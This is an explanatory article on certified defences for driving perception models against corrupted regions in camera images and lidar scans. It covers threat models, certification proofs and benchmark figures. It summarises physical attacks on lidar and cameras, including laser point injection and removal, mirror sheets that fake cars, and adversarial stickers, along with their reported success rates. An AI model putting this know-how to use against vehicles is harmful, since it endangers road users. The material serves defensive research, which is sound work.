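# Certified robustness of driving perception to corrupted regions in camera images and lidar scans

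## Corrupted regions and what a certificate promises

Certified robustness is the part of machine-learning security that uses proofs, rather than tests, to establish how a model behaves. In automated driving, it concerns perception models, which turn camera images and lidar scans into labels and boxes for the objects around a vehicle, which planning software then acts on. These models can fail badly when only a small part of their input is corrupted. A certified defence is a perception model designed so that, for a particular input, a computer can prove that no corruption confined to one bounded region will change the model's answer.

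The usual example of a corrupted region is a sticker on a stop sign. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" or made an object detector miss the sign. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can be attacked in a similar way. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) catalogues several methods, including spoofing the sensor and placing a purpose-built object in the scene. If an attacker uses one of these to falsify the reflections from the direction of a car thirty metres ahead, the detector may miss the car even though the rest of the scan is accurate.

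### How a camera and a lidar record a scene

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each holding three colour values, which most models rescale to lie between 0 and 1. These values don't include distance, so a model working from one camera has to infer depth from context.

A lidar measures depth directly. It emits a laser pulse, a photodiode detects the reflection, and the delay gives the distance. At the speed of light, a delay of 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 metres away. Each detected reflection is called a return. The distance from a return and the direction of its pulse give the position of a point in space, and the points from one sweep form a point cloud.

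Because the sensor fires along a fixed grid of directions, its raw output is already a kind of picture, the range image. *RangeDet* (2021) defines it as a matrix with one row per laser beam and one column per measurement in the sweep. All pixels in a row share a vertical angle and all pixels in a column share a horizontal one. Each pixel holds the range and the strength of the returned pulse. For a pixel with range r, horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ, *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) gives the point as

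x = r cos φ cos θ,  y = r cos φ sin θ,  z = r sin φ.

The angles are known in advance, so the ranges alone are enough to rebuild the point cloud. *Proteus* (2026), a paper on lidar compression, therefore treats the range image as the original and the point cloud as derived from it.

According to *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026), the VLP-16, an early automotive lidar, has 16 vertical channels and 1,800 horizontal bins, which makes 28,800 samples per turn. Its vertical field of view is 30 degrees, so at 30 metres neighbouring samples lie about 10 centimetres apart horizontally and a metre apart vertically. At that distance, the rear of a car 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall yields between 15 and 30 returns. An attacker could therefore determine all of this sensor's evidence for the car by controlling a few dozen values, though newer sensors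 are much denser.

A range image stores one range per direction, but a pulse that clips a leaf and then hits the wall behind it can produce two returns. When several points fall on one ray, *Into the LidarVerse* keeps the nearest. The format also requires a single viewpoint, so a cloud merged from several positions may not fit.

Many detectors therefore arrange the points in a bird's-eye-view grid. Cell (i, j) holds every point, whatever its height, with (i − 1)h ≤ x < ih and (j − 1)w ≤ y < jw, where h and w are the cell's side lengths. Objects keep the same size at any distance, as *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out, but most cells are empty and the grid no longer shows which object hid which. The column of space above a cell is called a pillar. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) trained a small network to summarise the points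 in each pillar, instead of using hand-picked statistics such as average height. With cells 16 centimetres wide, one scan filled 6,000 to 9,000 pillars and left about 97% of the grid empty.

Voxels also divide the height, forming small boxes. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of driving perception, describes the drawbacks of each format: voxels round off positions and use more memory as they get finer, pillars blur tall or vertically complex objects, and networks that work on the raw points keep the full geometry but are slow in dense streets. Empty space is normal in lidar data, whichever format a detector uses, and has no equivalent in a camera image.

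### Localised corruption

The formal definition, which Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, state for images, needs one line:

x' = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x''

Here x is the clean input, and p is a grid of the same size that holds 1 inside the corrupted region and 0 outside it. x'' is the content the attacker puts in the region, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For example, in a row of four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), a region covering the middle two is p = (0, 1, 1, 0). If the attacker writes 1.0 and 0.0 there, the model receives x' = (0.2, 1.0, 0.0, 0.8). The attacker may choose any content and any p from an agreed set P, for instance all squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The threat model is the set A(x) of every x' the attacker can produce this way.

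Most research on adversarial examples uses a different set of allowed inputs, which Yan and Yin (2025) define in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* as a ball around the clean input. Every pixel may change, provided the total change stays below some small ε. A sticker changes few pixels but can change them by any amount. An attacker who controls a square can also leave some of its pixels unchanged, so a proof for squares holds for any shape that fits inside one, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*.

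### Why testing is not enough

A certificate for an input x with correct label y is a proof that the defended model F satisfies

F(x') = y for all x' in A(x).

A certificate is difficult to establish because it must hold for all positions and contents of the corrupted region. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square covers 2% of the area and can sit in 37,249 positions. It contains 3,072 colour values of 256 levels each, so the number of possible contents has more than 7,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, and a defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against an untried one.

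Chiang and colleagues demonstrated this on two defences. Local Gradient Smoothing damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside adversarial patches. Digital Watermarking blanks out dense clusters of pixels to which the model's error is unusually sensitive. Against a standard attack with a 42-pixel square on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the defended models kept 78% and 56% accuracy. When the attacker took the defence into account in optimising the patch, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, even though the attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image.

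A finite calculation can cover every possible sticker of an allowed size. Suppose a classifier identifies a sign by majority vote over predictions from 100 small parts of the image, and a sticker of the allowed size can influence at most 20 of the votes. On the clean image, 75 votes go to "stop" and 25 to "speed limit". At worst, the sticker switches 20 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins 55 to 45, whatever is printed on the sticker. Had the clean vote been 65 to 35, the worst case would have been a 45 to 55 loss and there would be no certificate, although a successful sticker might still not exist.

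An attack gives an upper bound on a model's accuracy under the best possible attack, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For a 5-by-5-pixel square on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, Chiang and colleagues' certified models kept 29.1% accuracy under the attack they tried and were proven to keep at least 24.9% under any attack. Accuracy under the best possible attack lies between these figures, allowing for sampling error, since they ran the attack on only 400 images.

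### Accuracy, recovery and detection

A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test inputs that it labels correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and that also carry a certificate, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. If a model labels 810 of 1,000 test images correctly and 530 of those carry a certificate, its clean accuracy is 81% and its certified accuracy is 53%.

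Those numbers are close to measured ones. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured PatchCURE, a 2024 defence, at 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square 32 pixels wide. Certified accuracy rose to 63.5% for a square 16 pixels wide, which has a quarter of the area.

The measure has to include the correct label, because proving that a prediction is stable does not prove that it is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) constructed misclassified images that carried certificates against small changes to the whole image. A more important problem on the road is that the published figures come from clean test images, whereas a vehicle does not know whether the image it receives has been tampered with. In principle, a certificate computed on the received image would solve this problem. If the image is patched, its clean original differs from it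 only inside one allowed region, so the certificate also covers the original, and both must get the same label.

Zhou and colleagues proved that earlier defences of PatchCURE's type cannot issue such a certificate once the patch has changed the undefended model's answer. In their experiment with 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, PatchCURE certified none of the attacked images that the undefended model got wrong. Their method correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of them, but had a lower certified accuracy on clean images (57.8%).

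The guarantees so far are for certified recovery, which means the model still gives the correct output under attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) formalises it by adding a warning function to the classifier, so that an attack succeeds only if it produces a wrong label without a warning. If ten photographs of a stop sign each have a recovery certificate and an attacker puts a sticker in each, all ten are still classified as "stop". With detection certificates, three might be classified as "stop" and seven trigger a warning, or all ten might trigger a warning, because the proof only rules out a wrong label without a warning.

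The difference is considerable for a moving vehicle. The 2023 survey notes that detection does not stop an attacker from forcing a permanent alarm, so anyone with a sticker can stop a car that pulls over at every alarm. False alarms on clean images are another drawback and should count against clean accuracy, but the survey found three papers that left them out.

### Four premises

The voting example contains, in miniature, everything on which such a guarantee rests.

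1. **The region is bounded.** The defender knows in advance an upper limit on its size, and usually its shape and the number of regions too. A sticker larger than the limit could reach more than 20 votes.
2. **Its reach into the features is bounded.** A local feature is one cell of a network's internal feature map, and its receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it. The region must overlap only a limited number of receptive fields. Defences that mask the input itself need the equivalent, a mask that covers the region completely.
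3. **The rest of the input is intact.** The other 80 votes are exactly what they would have been without the attack. This is the term (1 − p) ⊙ x in the definition.
4. **The model still answers correctly when part of the evidence is removed.** The untouched votes have to carry the decision even if the others are worthless or hostile.

Engineers can establish the second premise from the design of the network and its masks, and the verification procedure checks the fourth for every input. The first and third are claims about the world that no calculation on a received image can confirm. Zhou and colleagues assume that every input to the deployed system is either a clean image or a clean image with an allowed patch.

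### From the first certificate to three techniques

Chiang and colleagues released the first certified patch defence in October 2019, using bound propagation, the earliest of the three techniques in the 2023 survey's classification. The verifier checks each patch position in turn. It assigns every pixel under the patch the interval from 0 to 1, keeps the exact value of every other pixel, and propagates these intervals through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still higher than the highest possible score for any other class, no patch at that position can cause a misclassification. The intervals widen from layer to layer, and training a network to keep them narrow takes a lot of computation. Chiang and colleagues' best model for 5-pixel squares on CIFAR-10 reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy, and they did not expect the method to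 scale to ImageNet.

Small receptive fields followed within months, in three separate works from early 2020, including PatchGuard. They made certification feasible on ImageNet, but a feature computed from a small part of an image carries less information, and the survey put the clean accuracy of this family at roughly 50 to 70%, against more than 80% for undefended models. The third technique, masking, covers parts of the input and compares the model's answers. It was first used for detection, in April 2020, and by August 2021 PatchCleanser had extended it to recovery while losing only about one percentage point of clean accuracy. Masking requires running the model on dozens of masked copies or more, and the survey estimated the computational overhead of the best defences at 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

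Of the 17 defences in the survey, 14 dealt only with image classification, two with object detection and one with labelling every pixel of an image. None dealt with lidar. Xiang and colleagues listed open problems including 3D point clouds, multiple patches and patches that grow in the image as the vehicle approaches.

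## What counts as a region in a lidar scan

A sticker in a photograph covers a block of neighbouring pixels, which determines how many values the attacker controls and in which directions they lie. Lidar data has no equally obvious unit. An attacker may control a number of points, a range of angles, a volume of space or the surface of a physical object, and limiting one of these usually doesn't usefully limit the others. A certificate for a lidar detector therefore has to specify which one it covers.

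### Four meanings of a patch

Let x be the clean scan and x' the corrupted one, both as sets of points. The simplest threat model is a point budget k, which lets the attacker add, delete or move up to k points anywhere in the scan. If x \ x' stands for the points that disappear and x' \ x for those that appear, the condition is

max(|x \ x'|, |x' \ x|) ≤ k.

Moving a point removes it from one place and adds it in another, but taking the maximum counts this as one change. Suppose an attacker deletes 100 returns, one every 3.6 degrees around the vehicle. This fits a budget of 100, but no narrow sector, small box or single object contains all the deletions.

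A range of angles limits the direction instead. The attacker picks a central direction (θ₀, φ₀), a width α and a height β, and may change everything the sensor records in the directions with

|θ − θ₀| ≤ α/2 and |φ − φ₀| ≤ β/2,

where θ wraps around at 360 degrees. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use this definition to simulate removal attacks. An example is a sector 5 degrees wide in which every return out to 100 metres disappears. It can contain more than 2,000 points and a whole row of parked cars, far more than a small point budget, a car-sized box or a single object would allow.

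If the region is a volume V, such as a box of fixed size in metres, x and x' must contain the same points outside V. A box 4.5 metres long that stands broadside on, 3 metres from the sensor, spans 74 degrees and can hold thousands of points. If an attacker filled it with floating points, no solid object would have the same effect, because a solid object would also block the returns from behind the box, which this definition leaves intact.

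*Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (You, Hau and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attacker who controls only a patch of the box around a car, such as its edges, its nearest corner or an X across its floor. The attacker can shift points in the patch by up to 2 metres along their rays. Shifting 400 points in the X made the PointPillars detector miss 91.7% of cars within 10 metres. The patch limits where shifted points start, but they may land outside it, so a certificate for a volume would have to cover both their original and final positions.

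The attacker chooses a solid object up to an agreed size and where to put it, and optics determines what happens along each ray. A pulse that hits the object first gives a return from its surface. If the surface absorbs or deflects the pulse, there may be no return, or a misplaced one from whatever the pulse hits next. All other pulses behave as before. A square of cardboard one metre wide spans 11 degrees from 5 metres away and gives a VLP-16 about 300 returns, but from 50 metres it spans about 1 degree and gives at most six. It also removes returns from the road behind it, outside the volume it occupies. Its effect on the scan therefore can't be described by a fixed number of points, angle or volume, even though its size is fixed.

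### A wedge from above and in the range image

The space that a lidar sees through a given range of angles is a frustum, a wedge with its tip at the sensor. Seen from above, a frustum of width α (in radians) that reaches a distance r has an area of ½r²α. For 5 degrees and 100 metres, this gives

½ × 100² × 0.0873 ≈ 436 square metres.

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 square metres. On a bird's-eye-view grid with the 16-centimetre cells that PointPillars uses, the car would cover about 320 cells and the frustum about 17,000. The frustum widens from less than a metre at a distance of 10 metres to nearly 9 metres at 100 metres, so a single rectangle around it would cover about 870 square metres.

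The same frustum is compact in the range image. For the lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings, Zhang and colleagues use a grid of 2,651 columns and 64 rows. Five degrees spans 37 columns, so the corrupted region is a rectangle 37 columns wide and 64 rows high, or 1.4% of the image. The rectangle stays the same size whether the frustum reaches 20 metres or 100. But a frustum that crosses the seam where the sweep starts and ends becomes two rectangles.

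The bird's-eye-view grid has the advantage for a volume, because a car-sized box covers a constant area on it. In the range image, the same box fills about 540 columns when it is broadside to the sensor at 3 metres and only 15 when viewed from behind at 50 metres. Laser attacks act on directions, so a defence against them has reason to define its regions in the range image, even if the detector works on a bird's-eye-view grid. The defence can delete a sector from the raw scan before the detector builds the grid.

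### Attacks on real sensors

In point injection, the attacker fires laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues injected 140 points this way in 2020. By 2023, Jin and colleagues could inject up to 4,200, and two similar detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, reported false objects at rates of 51 to 98%. In 2025, attackers injected 16,000 points using electromagnetic interference instead of light. A limit on injected points set to match the 2020 attack would be more than a hundred times too low for the 2025 attack.

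Besides creating false objects, an attack can disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, as the one in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) does with points from a single roadside device. According to an earlier analysis that the paper cites, an error of 29 centimetres may be enough to take the vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road.

Point removal makes real objects disappear from the scan. Lidar systems normally favour the strongest reflection on each ray and discard anything very close to the sensor, and Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) exploited both features in *You Can't See Me*. A strong false echo at close range displaces the real return, and the system then discards the false one too. Indoors, with the laser 2.5 metres from a VLP-16, they reliably removed every point across 45 degrees, or 3,600 returns.

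Their outdoor tests went up to 10 metres, and the attack was weaker at longer distances and in daylight. With the laser 8 metres from a stationary lidar, they removed every point of a pedestrian walking 4 metres in front of the lidar. They also drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting from 5 metres away. The attack's success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points and 83.6% for removing all of them.

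These results are for a slow car at short range, and the hardware has improved since. Zhang and colleagues base their simulations on measurements that Sato and colleagues published in 2025. In those measurements, the attack removed 97 to 100% of the points in sectors 10 to 40 degrees wide, and 90% in sectors of 50 and 60 degrees.

An attacker can also remove points without a laser. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a roughly car-sized mirror sheet flat on a road to make detectors report a car that wasn't there. The mirror deflected the pulses away from the sensor, and the average share of missing points ranged from 96.5% to 99.8% across five lidar models at distances up to 14 metres. A real car casts a "shadow" in the scan, an area behind it without returns, and detectors had learned to associate such gaps with cars. PointPillars reported a non-existent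 car in all 50 scans from 10 metres away and in 98% of those from 15 metres, but in none from 5, 20 or 25 metres. SECOND did so in 98% of scans from 10 metres and in none from 15.

The mirror attack's success depends heavily on the detector's training data. Both detectors were trained on KITTI, an older driving dataset whose annotators also labelled cars completely hidden from the lidar. Of its 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no lidar points. The attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, which label only objects with lidar points. In simulation, it also failed against PointRCNN, a detector that works on individual points. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes mirror attacks that not only hide objects but also create reflections that look like new ones.

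Adversarial objects add points to the scan. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish purpose-built shapes, which attackers optimise in simulation and can 3D-print, from everyday items such as cardboard or hovering drones. In the attack they consider, objects around a parked vehicle cause the detector to miss it, typically from a few tens of metres away. The vehicle still reflects the laser, so its points remain in the scan. Their defence assumes no limit on the number, size or position of the objects, which is realistic, but a certificate requires such a limit.

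### How current detectors respond

Most of these physical tests used older detectors. For the ATLAS benchmark, published in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues simulated laser attacks on nine newer detectors. They took 195 Waymo driving sequences of about 20 seconds each and alternated between 32 clean scans and 32 attacked ones (3.2 seconds of each). Six versions of the data contain a false car, replayed from the recorded points of a real one. The false car has between 100 and 1,000 points and either stays in one place on the road or moves along with the vehicle. In six other versions, the attacker removes points from a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real car, at the rates that Sato and colleagues measured.

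An injection succeeds if the detector outputs a box that matches the false car, and a removal succeeds if no box matches the real car. Two boxes match if the volume they share is at least 70% of the volume they cover together. Under this strict criterion, a detector that finds the real car but misjudges its position can count as having missed it. The table gives results for four of the nine detectors. The clean score is mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. The injection column is for a stationary false car of 500 to 1,000 points.

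| Detector | Past data used | Clean score | False car accepted | Real car missed, 20° | Real car missed, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | none | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| DSVT | none | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8-scan window | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32-scan history of candidate boxes | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Detectors with higher scores on clean data were generally more robust to removal but less robust to injection. Overall accuracy barely reflects this weakness to injection. PTT scored 74.9 both on clean data and under the injection attack, even though it identified half of the false cars as real.

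Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept false cars because of a common training method, in which engineers copy cars from one scan and paste them into others, much as an attacker does. This is plausible, but their follow-up experiment changed a detector's memory, not its training data, so it does not test the idea directly. Their results suggest that using several scans at once also contributes. Combining four scans instead of using one raises the share of false cars that CenterPoint accepts from 32% to 45%, and lowers the share of real cars it misses at 60 degrees from 77% to 59%. A stationary false car accumulates points over several scans, just as a real one does.

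The widest sectors were not the most dangerous, because the simulated attack leaves a tenth of the points in place at 50 and 60 degrees, and these were often enough for the detectors. A certificate can't be based on those remaining points, so certifying a 60-degree sector is always harder than certifying a 20-degree one.

An attacker may not need a continuous sector. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, divided the view of each target into frustums 1 degree wide and attacked the ones that mattered most to the detector. On nuScenes, attacking 20 frustums hid 96.6% of cars between 5 and 8 metres away. Two simulated versions of earlier attacks, which concentrated on the centre of the car, hid 78.3% and 73.5% with the same number of frustums. On KITTI, attacking three frustums hid 97% of pedestrians. The study is entirely digital, but the attack still worked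 well with realistic aiming errors and with the lower removal rates that Sato and colleagues found at higher speeds.

A certificate for a single 20-degree sector doesn't cover twenty separate frustums spread over 40 degrees, even if their total width is also 20 degrees. The defender would have to certify the full 40 degrees or allow for several regions at once.

The harm an attack does also depends on whether it moves points or adds them. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five digital attacks on four detectors, using nuScenes and Waymo data. On nuScenes, an attack that moved points cut average precision for cars by 65.5% for CenterPoint and 10% for PointPillars. An attack that added points cut it by 3.9% for CenterPoint and 85.4% for PointPillars. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that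 voxel-based detectors such as CenterPoint depend on fine geometric detail, while the coarser pillars in PointPillars make it sensitive to extra points. The attacks were not restricted to one physical region, so the results are weak evidence about patches. But they show that a budget that counts additions, deletions and moves equally combines threats of very different severity.

### The covered-object limit

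Some localised corruptions defeat any defence that uses the scan alone. Suppose two scans show the same road, one with a car and one without, and differ only inside a region R. An attacker who controls R can turn both into the same third scan, for instance by deleting every point in R. The detector must then give the same answer for both scenes, so it either reports a car on the empty road or misses the real one. No such defence can therefore hold a recovery certificate for both scenes.

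It is easy for a removal attack to reach this limit. A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres spans

2 × arctan(0.9 / 20) ≈ 5.2 degrees.

The 45-degree sector that Cao and colleagues achieved indoors would be 15.3 metres wide at that distance, wider than four traffic lanes. If the sector is centred on the car, it covers the car's whole rear from any distance beyond 2.2 metres. A 20-degree sector covers it beyond about 5 metres. At 20 degrees, the simulated attack removes every point, and each of the nine detectors in ATLAS missed between 94% and 100% of its targets.

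Whether a region covers all the evidence also depends on the kind of region. A car's shadow lies in the same directions as the car, so a range of angles that contains the car also contains its shadow, but a box around the car leaves the shadow out. If an attacker could delete only the points inside the box, the gap in the road behind it would remain, and the mirror experiments show that some detectors respond to such gaps. The limit doesn't apply to the parked vehicle among adversarial objects either, because the scan still contains the vehicle's own returns, though a defence may fail to separate them from the added points.

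Certified detection, which only requires a warning, partly solves this problem. If an attacker can only delete points, the deletion leaves a hole in the scan, and the defence can raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues' check, based on the angles of the missing points, caught every attack in their tests with almost no false alarms. But telling an attack from an ordinary gap can be much harder. For their frustum study, You and colleagues reimplemented an earlier check based on shadows, and it raised false alarms in 61% of 7,481 clean KITTI scenes, often because the background was naturally sparse. If the attacker can also write convincing road points into the region, the corrupted scan can be identical to a clean scan of an empty road, so a detector that raises no alarm on the clean scan can't raise one on the corrupted scan.

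A defence needs evidence from outside the corrupted input to get past the limit. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that jamming, which floods the sensor with false pulses, makes the points nearly random, so its method uses the full light signal that the sensor received before it calculated any points. Earlier scans can also help, but only briefly. In the ATLAS tests with a 40-degree sector, the four-scan version of CenterPoint missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked scan and about 90% after 0.4 seconds, when all four scans were corrupted.

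A camera still sees the car during a lidar attack, but this helps only if the detector can act on the image alone. Cao and colleagues simulated their attack on three systems that combine a camera with lidar, and left the images unchanged. When the attack covered a 24-degree sector, the detection rate for cars fell from 72% to 6% in Frustum-ConvNet and from 82% to 8% in AVOD. It fell from 44% to zero in the fusion module of Autoware, an open-source driving system. That module requires the camera and lidar detections to overlap by at least half.

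## Limiting how many features a patch can reach

In the earlier voting example, a sticker could influence only 20 of the 100 votes. An ordinary image classifier has no such limit, because nearly all of its internal features can depend on any given pixel. PatchGuard and the related defences of 2020 rebuild the classifier so that a patch can corrupt only a small, known number of local features, and then combine the features in a way that keeps the corrupted ones from dominating.

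### Why a small patch defeats an ordinary network

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, turns an image into a grid of local features. It averages them, and a final layer converts the average into one score per class. Since both steps are linear, the final layer can instead score each local feature separately, and averaging those scores gives the same result. Each class then has its own map of scores, one per local feature, which Xiang and colleagues call class evidence in their PatchGuard paper.

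The receptive field of a local feature in ResNet-50 is 483 by 483 pixels, but the input image is usually only 224 pixels wide. A feature centred in one corner can therefore depend on a patch in the opposite corner, but most of the influence comes from the middle of the field. If two layers each combine three neighbouring cells, the five input cells enter the result 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. With three layers the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, and the imbalance grows with each added layer.

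Xiang and colleagues measured how a patch changes local features by attacking 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a square covering 3% of the pixels. They tried five random positions on each image and kept the most successful. The share of local features that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the model misclassified 99.9% of the images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. The model misclassified 99.1% of those images even though nearly 44% of the features still favoured the correct class.

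A few corrupted features can outweigh many correct ones because the network averages their scores. Suppose nine features each give "stop" a score of 5 and "speed limit" a score of 0, and a patch makes the tenth give "stop" a score of 0 and "speed limit" a score of 100. The averages are 4.5 for "stop" and 10 for "speed limit", so the network chooses "speed limit". The attacks on ResNet-50 worked this way, producing a few extremely large values. A defence has to limit both the number of corrupted features and how much each one can affect the result.

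### Counting the features within reach

The simplest way to shrink the receptive field is to use smaller filters. With two layers of three-cell filters, each output depends on five input cells, but if the second layer's filters are only one cell wide, it depends on three. BagNet replaces many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. Brendel and Bethge designed it to make a network's decisions easier to interpret. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses BagNet to protect object detectors and lists versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

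Along one axis of the image, let p be the width of the patch, r the width of a receptive field and s the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields. Field number i covers the pixels from is to is + r − 1. A patch that starts at pixel a covers the pixels from a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when

a − r + 1 ≤ is ≤ a + p − 1.

This range contains p + r − 1 consecutive whole numbers. Among L consecutive whole numbers, at most L/s, rounded up, are multiples of s. The patch therefore reaches at most

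w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along that axis, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a patch 32 pixels wide and the BagNet with a 17-pixel field and a stride of 8, this gives

w = ⌈(32 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 6.

The patch covers 2% of the image and reaches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 local features, or 5.3%. It would reach at most 25 features with a 9-pixel receptive field and 64 with a 33-pixel one. By the same formula, a patch 192 pixels wide can reach all 26 features across the width of the map. Xiang and colleagues report that the defence can do no better than guess at that size.

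The formula counts every feature that the patch could influence, even weakly. A tighter count might be possible because most of the influence on a feature comes from the middle of its receptive field. Xiang and colleagues list this as an open question in their 2023 survey. Proving a tighter count would require a bound on the influence of the outer pixels, because an attacker may choose extreme values for them.

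### Robust masking

PatchGuard combines the features by robust masking, which works as follows:

1. In each class's evidence map, set all negative values to zero.
2. For each class, slide a window of w by w features over the map and add up the evidence at every position.
3. Remove the window with the highest total for that class.
4. Add up the evidence that remains.
5. Output the class with the highest remaining total.

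Each class has its own window, so the defence may remove the upper left of the map for "stop" and the lower right for "speed limit". Step 1 stops an attacker from giving the correct class a very large negative score in a few cells. It reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, because negative values contribute little to correct predictions on them. On ImageNette, it lowered the accuracy of the 17-pixel BagNet from 95.9% to 95.5%.

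An optional threshold T restricts step 3 to windows that hold more than a share T of the class's total evidence. Xiang and colleagues set T to zero, so the defence removes a window for every class with any evidence, even when the image has no patch. This usually removes little of the evidence in a clean image, because that evidence is spread over many features. PatchGuard's clean accuracy on ImageNette was 95.0% with T at zero and 95.5% without masking.

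### The bound on a wrong class

Take one wrong class, and let M be a window that contains every feature the patch reaches. Let t be the class's evidence outside M, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence that the attacker creates inside M. The defence removes a window D that holds evidence e′. The class's final score is then

t + e − e′.

Xiang and colleagues bound this score by considering four cases.

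- D is the same window as M. Then e′ = e, and the score is t.
- D and M don't overlap. The defence always picks the window with the most evidence, so e′ ≥ e, and the score is at most t.
- D and M partly overlap. Let q₁ be the evidence found only in D, q₂ the evidence in both and q₃ the evidence only in M. Then e = q₂ + q₃ and e′ = q₁ + q₂. Since e′ ≥ e, it follows that q₃ ≤ q₁, and the score t + q₃ − q₁ is at most t.
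- The defence removes nothing, because no window exceeds the threshold. Then e / (t + e) ≤ T, which means that e ≤ tT / (1 − T). The score t + e is at most t / (1 − T).

When T is zero, the bound is t in all four cases, so the wrong class ends up with no more evidence than it already had outside M, however much the attacker puts into M.

The attacker minimises the correct class's score by setting its evidence in M to zero. The defence then lowers the score further by removing the strongest window of genuine evidence. If t is now the correct class's evidence outside M, and b is the largest amount in any window once M is empty, the score is t − b. Leaving some evidence e in M would raise the total by e and the strongest window by at most e, so the score could not fall below t − b.

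The certification test compares these two bounds. With T at zero, an image gets a certificate if, for every position of M and every wrong class,

(correct-class evidence outside M) − b > (wrong-class evidence outside M).

The published algorithm also accepts a tie, which is strictly safe only if ties go to the correct class. With a 6-by-6 window on a 26-by-26 map, M has 441 possible positions, and each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes. That makes about 440,000 comparisons, but they require only sums over maps from a single run of the network.

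### A map of ten cells

For example, suppose a sign classifier has a row of ten features, and a patch can reach two neighbouring ones. On the clean image, features 1 to 8 each hold one unit of evidence for "stop", and features 9 and 10 each hold one unit for "speed limit". Robust masking removes two units from each class, so "stop" wins 6 to 0.

Suppose the patch reaches cells 1 and 2. The attacker erases the evidence for "stop" there, which leaves 6, and the mask removes another 2, which leaves 4. If the attacker also writes 100 for "speed limit" into both cells, the total for "speed limit" rises to 202, but the mask removes 200 and leaves 2. If the attacker writes a smaller value of 0.5 into each cell, the total is 3, and the mask removes cells 9 and 10 instead, which leaves 1. No other choice of values leaves "speed limit" with more than 2 after masking. Without masking, the attack with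 two values of 100 would have won 202 to 6.

The test has to cover every pair of neighbouring cells:

| Corrupted cells | "Stop" keeps at least | "Speed limit" gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| any pair within cells 1 to 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 6 | 0 |

"Stop" wins in every row, so the image has a certificate. If the clean evidence had been cells 1 to 6 for "stop" and cells 7 to 10 for "speed limit", the worst case would be 2 against 4, and the test would fail.

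### Clipping, voting and training for the certificate

Other defences keep the corrupted features but limit how much each one can contribute. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) passes each score u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), whose values always lie between −1 and 1. A score of 20 becomes 0, 40 becomes 0.76, and 1,000 becomes practically 1. At worst, a corrupted feature contributes −1 to the correct class and +1 to a wrong one, a difference of 2. If the patch reaches k features, the correct class must lead by more than 2k on the untouched features to guarantee a correct prediction.

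*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that classifies images by voting. The method blanks out everything except one vertical band and has an ordinary network classify what is left. It repeats this for every position of the band and chooses the class with the most votes. Earlier smoothing methods kept randomly scattered pixels instead. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from a 28-by-28 image, so those methods could only sample the votes, and their guarantees held only with high probability. A band has only as many positions as the image has columns, so this method can count every vote and give an exact guarantee.

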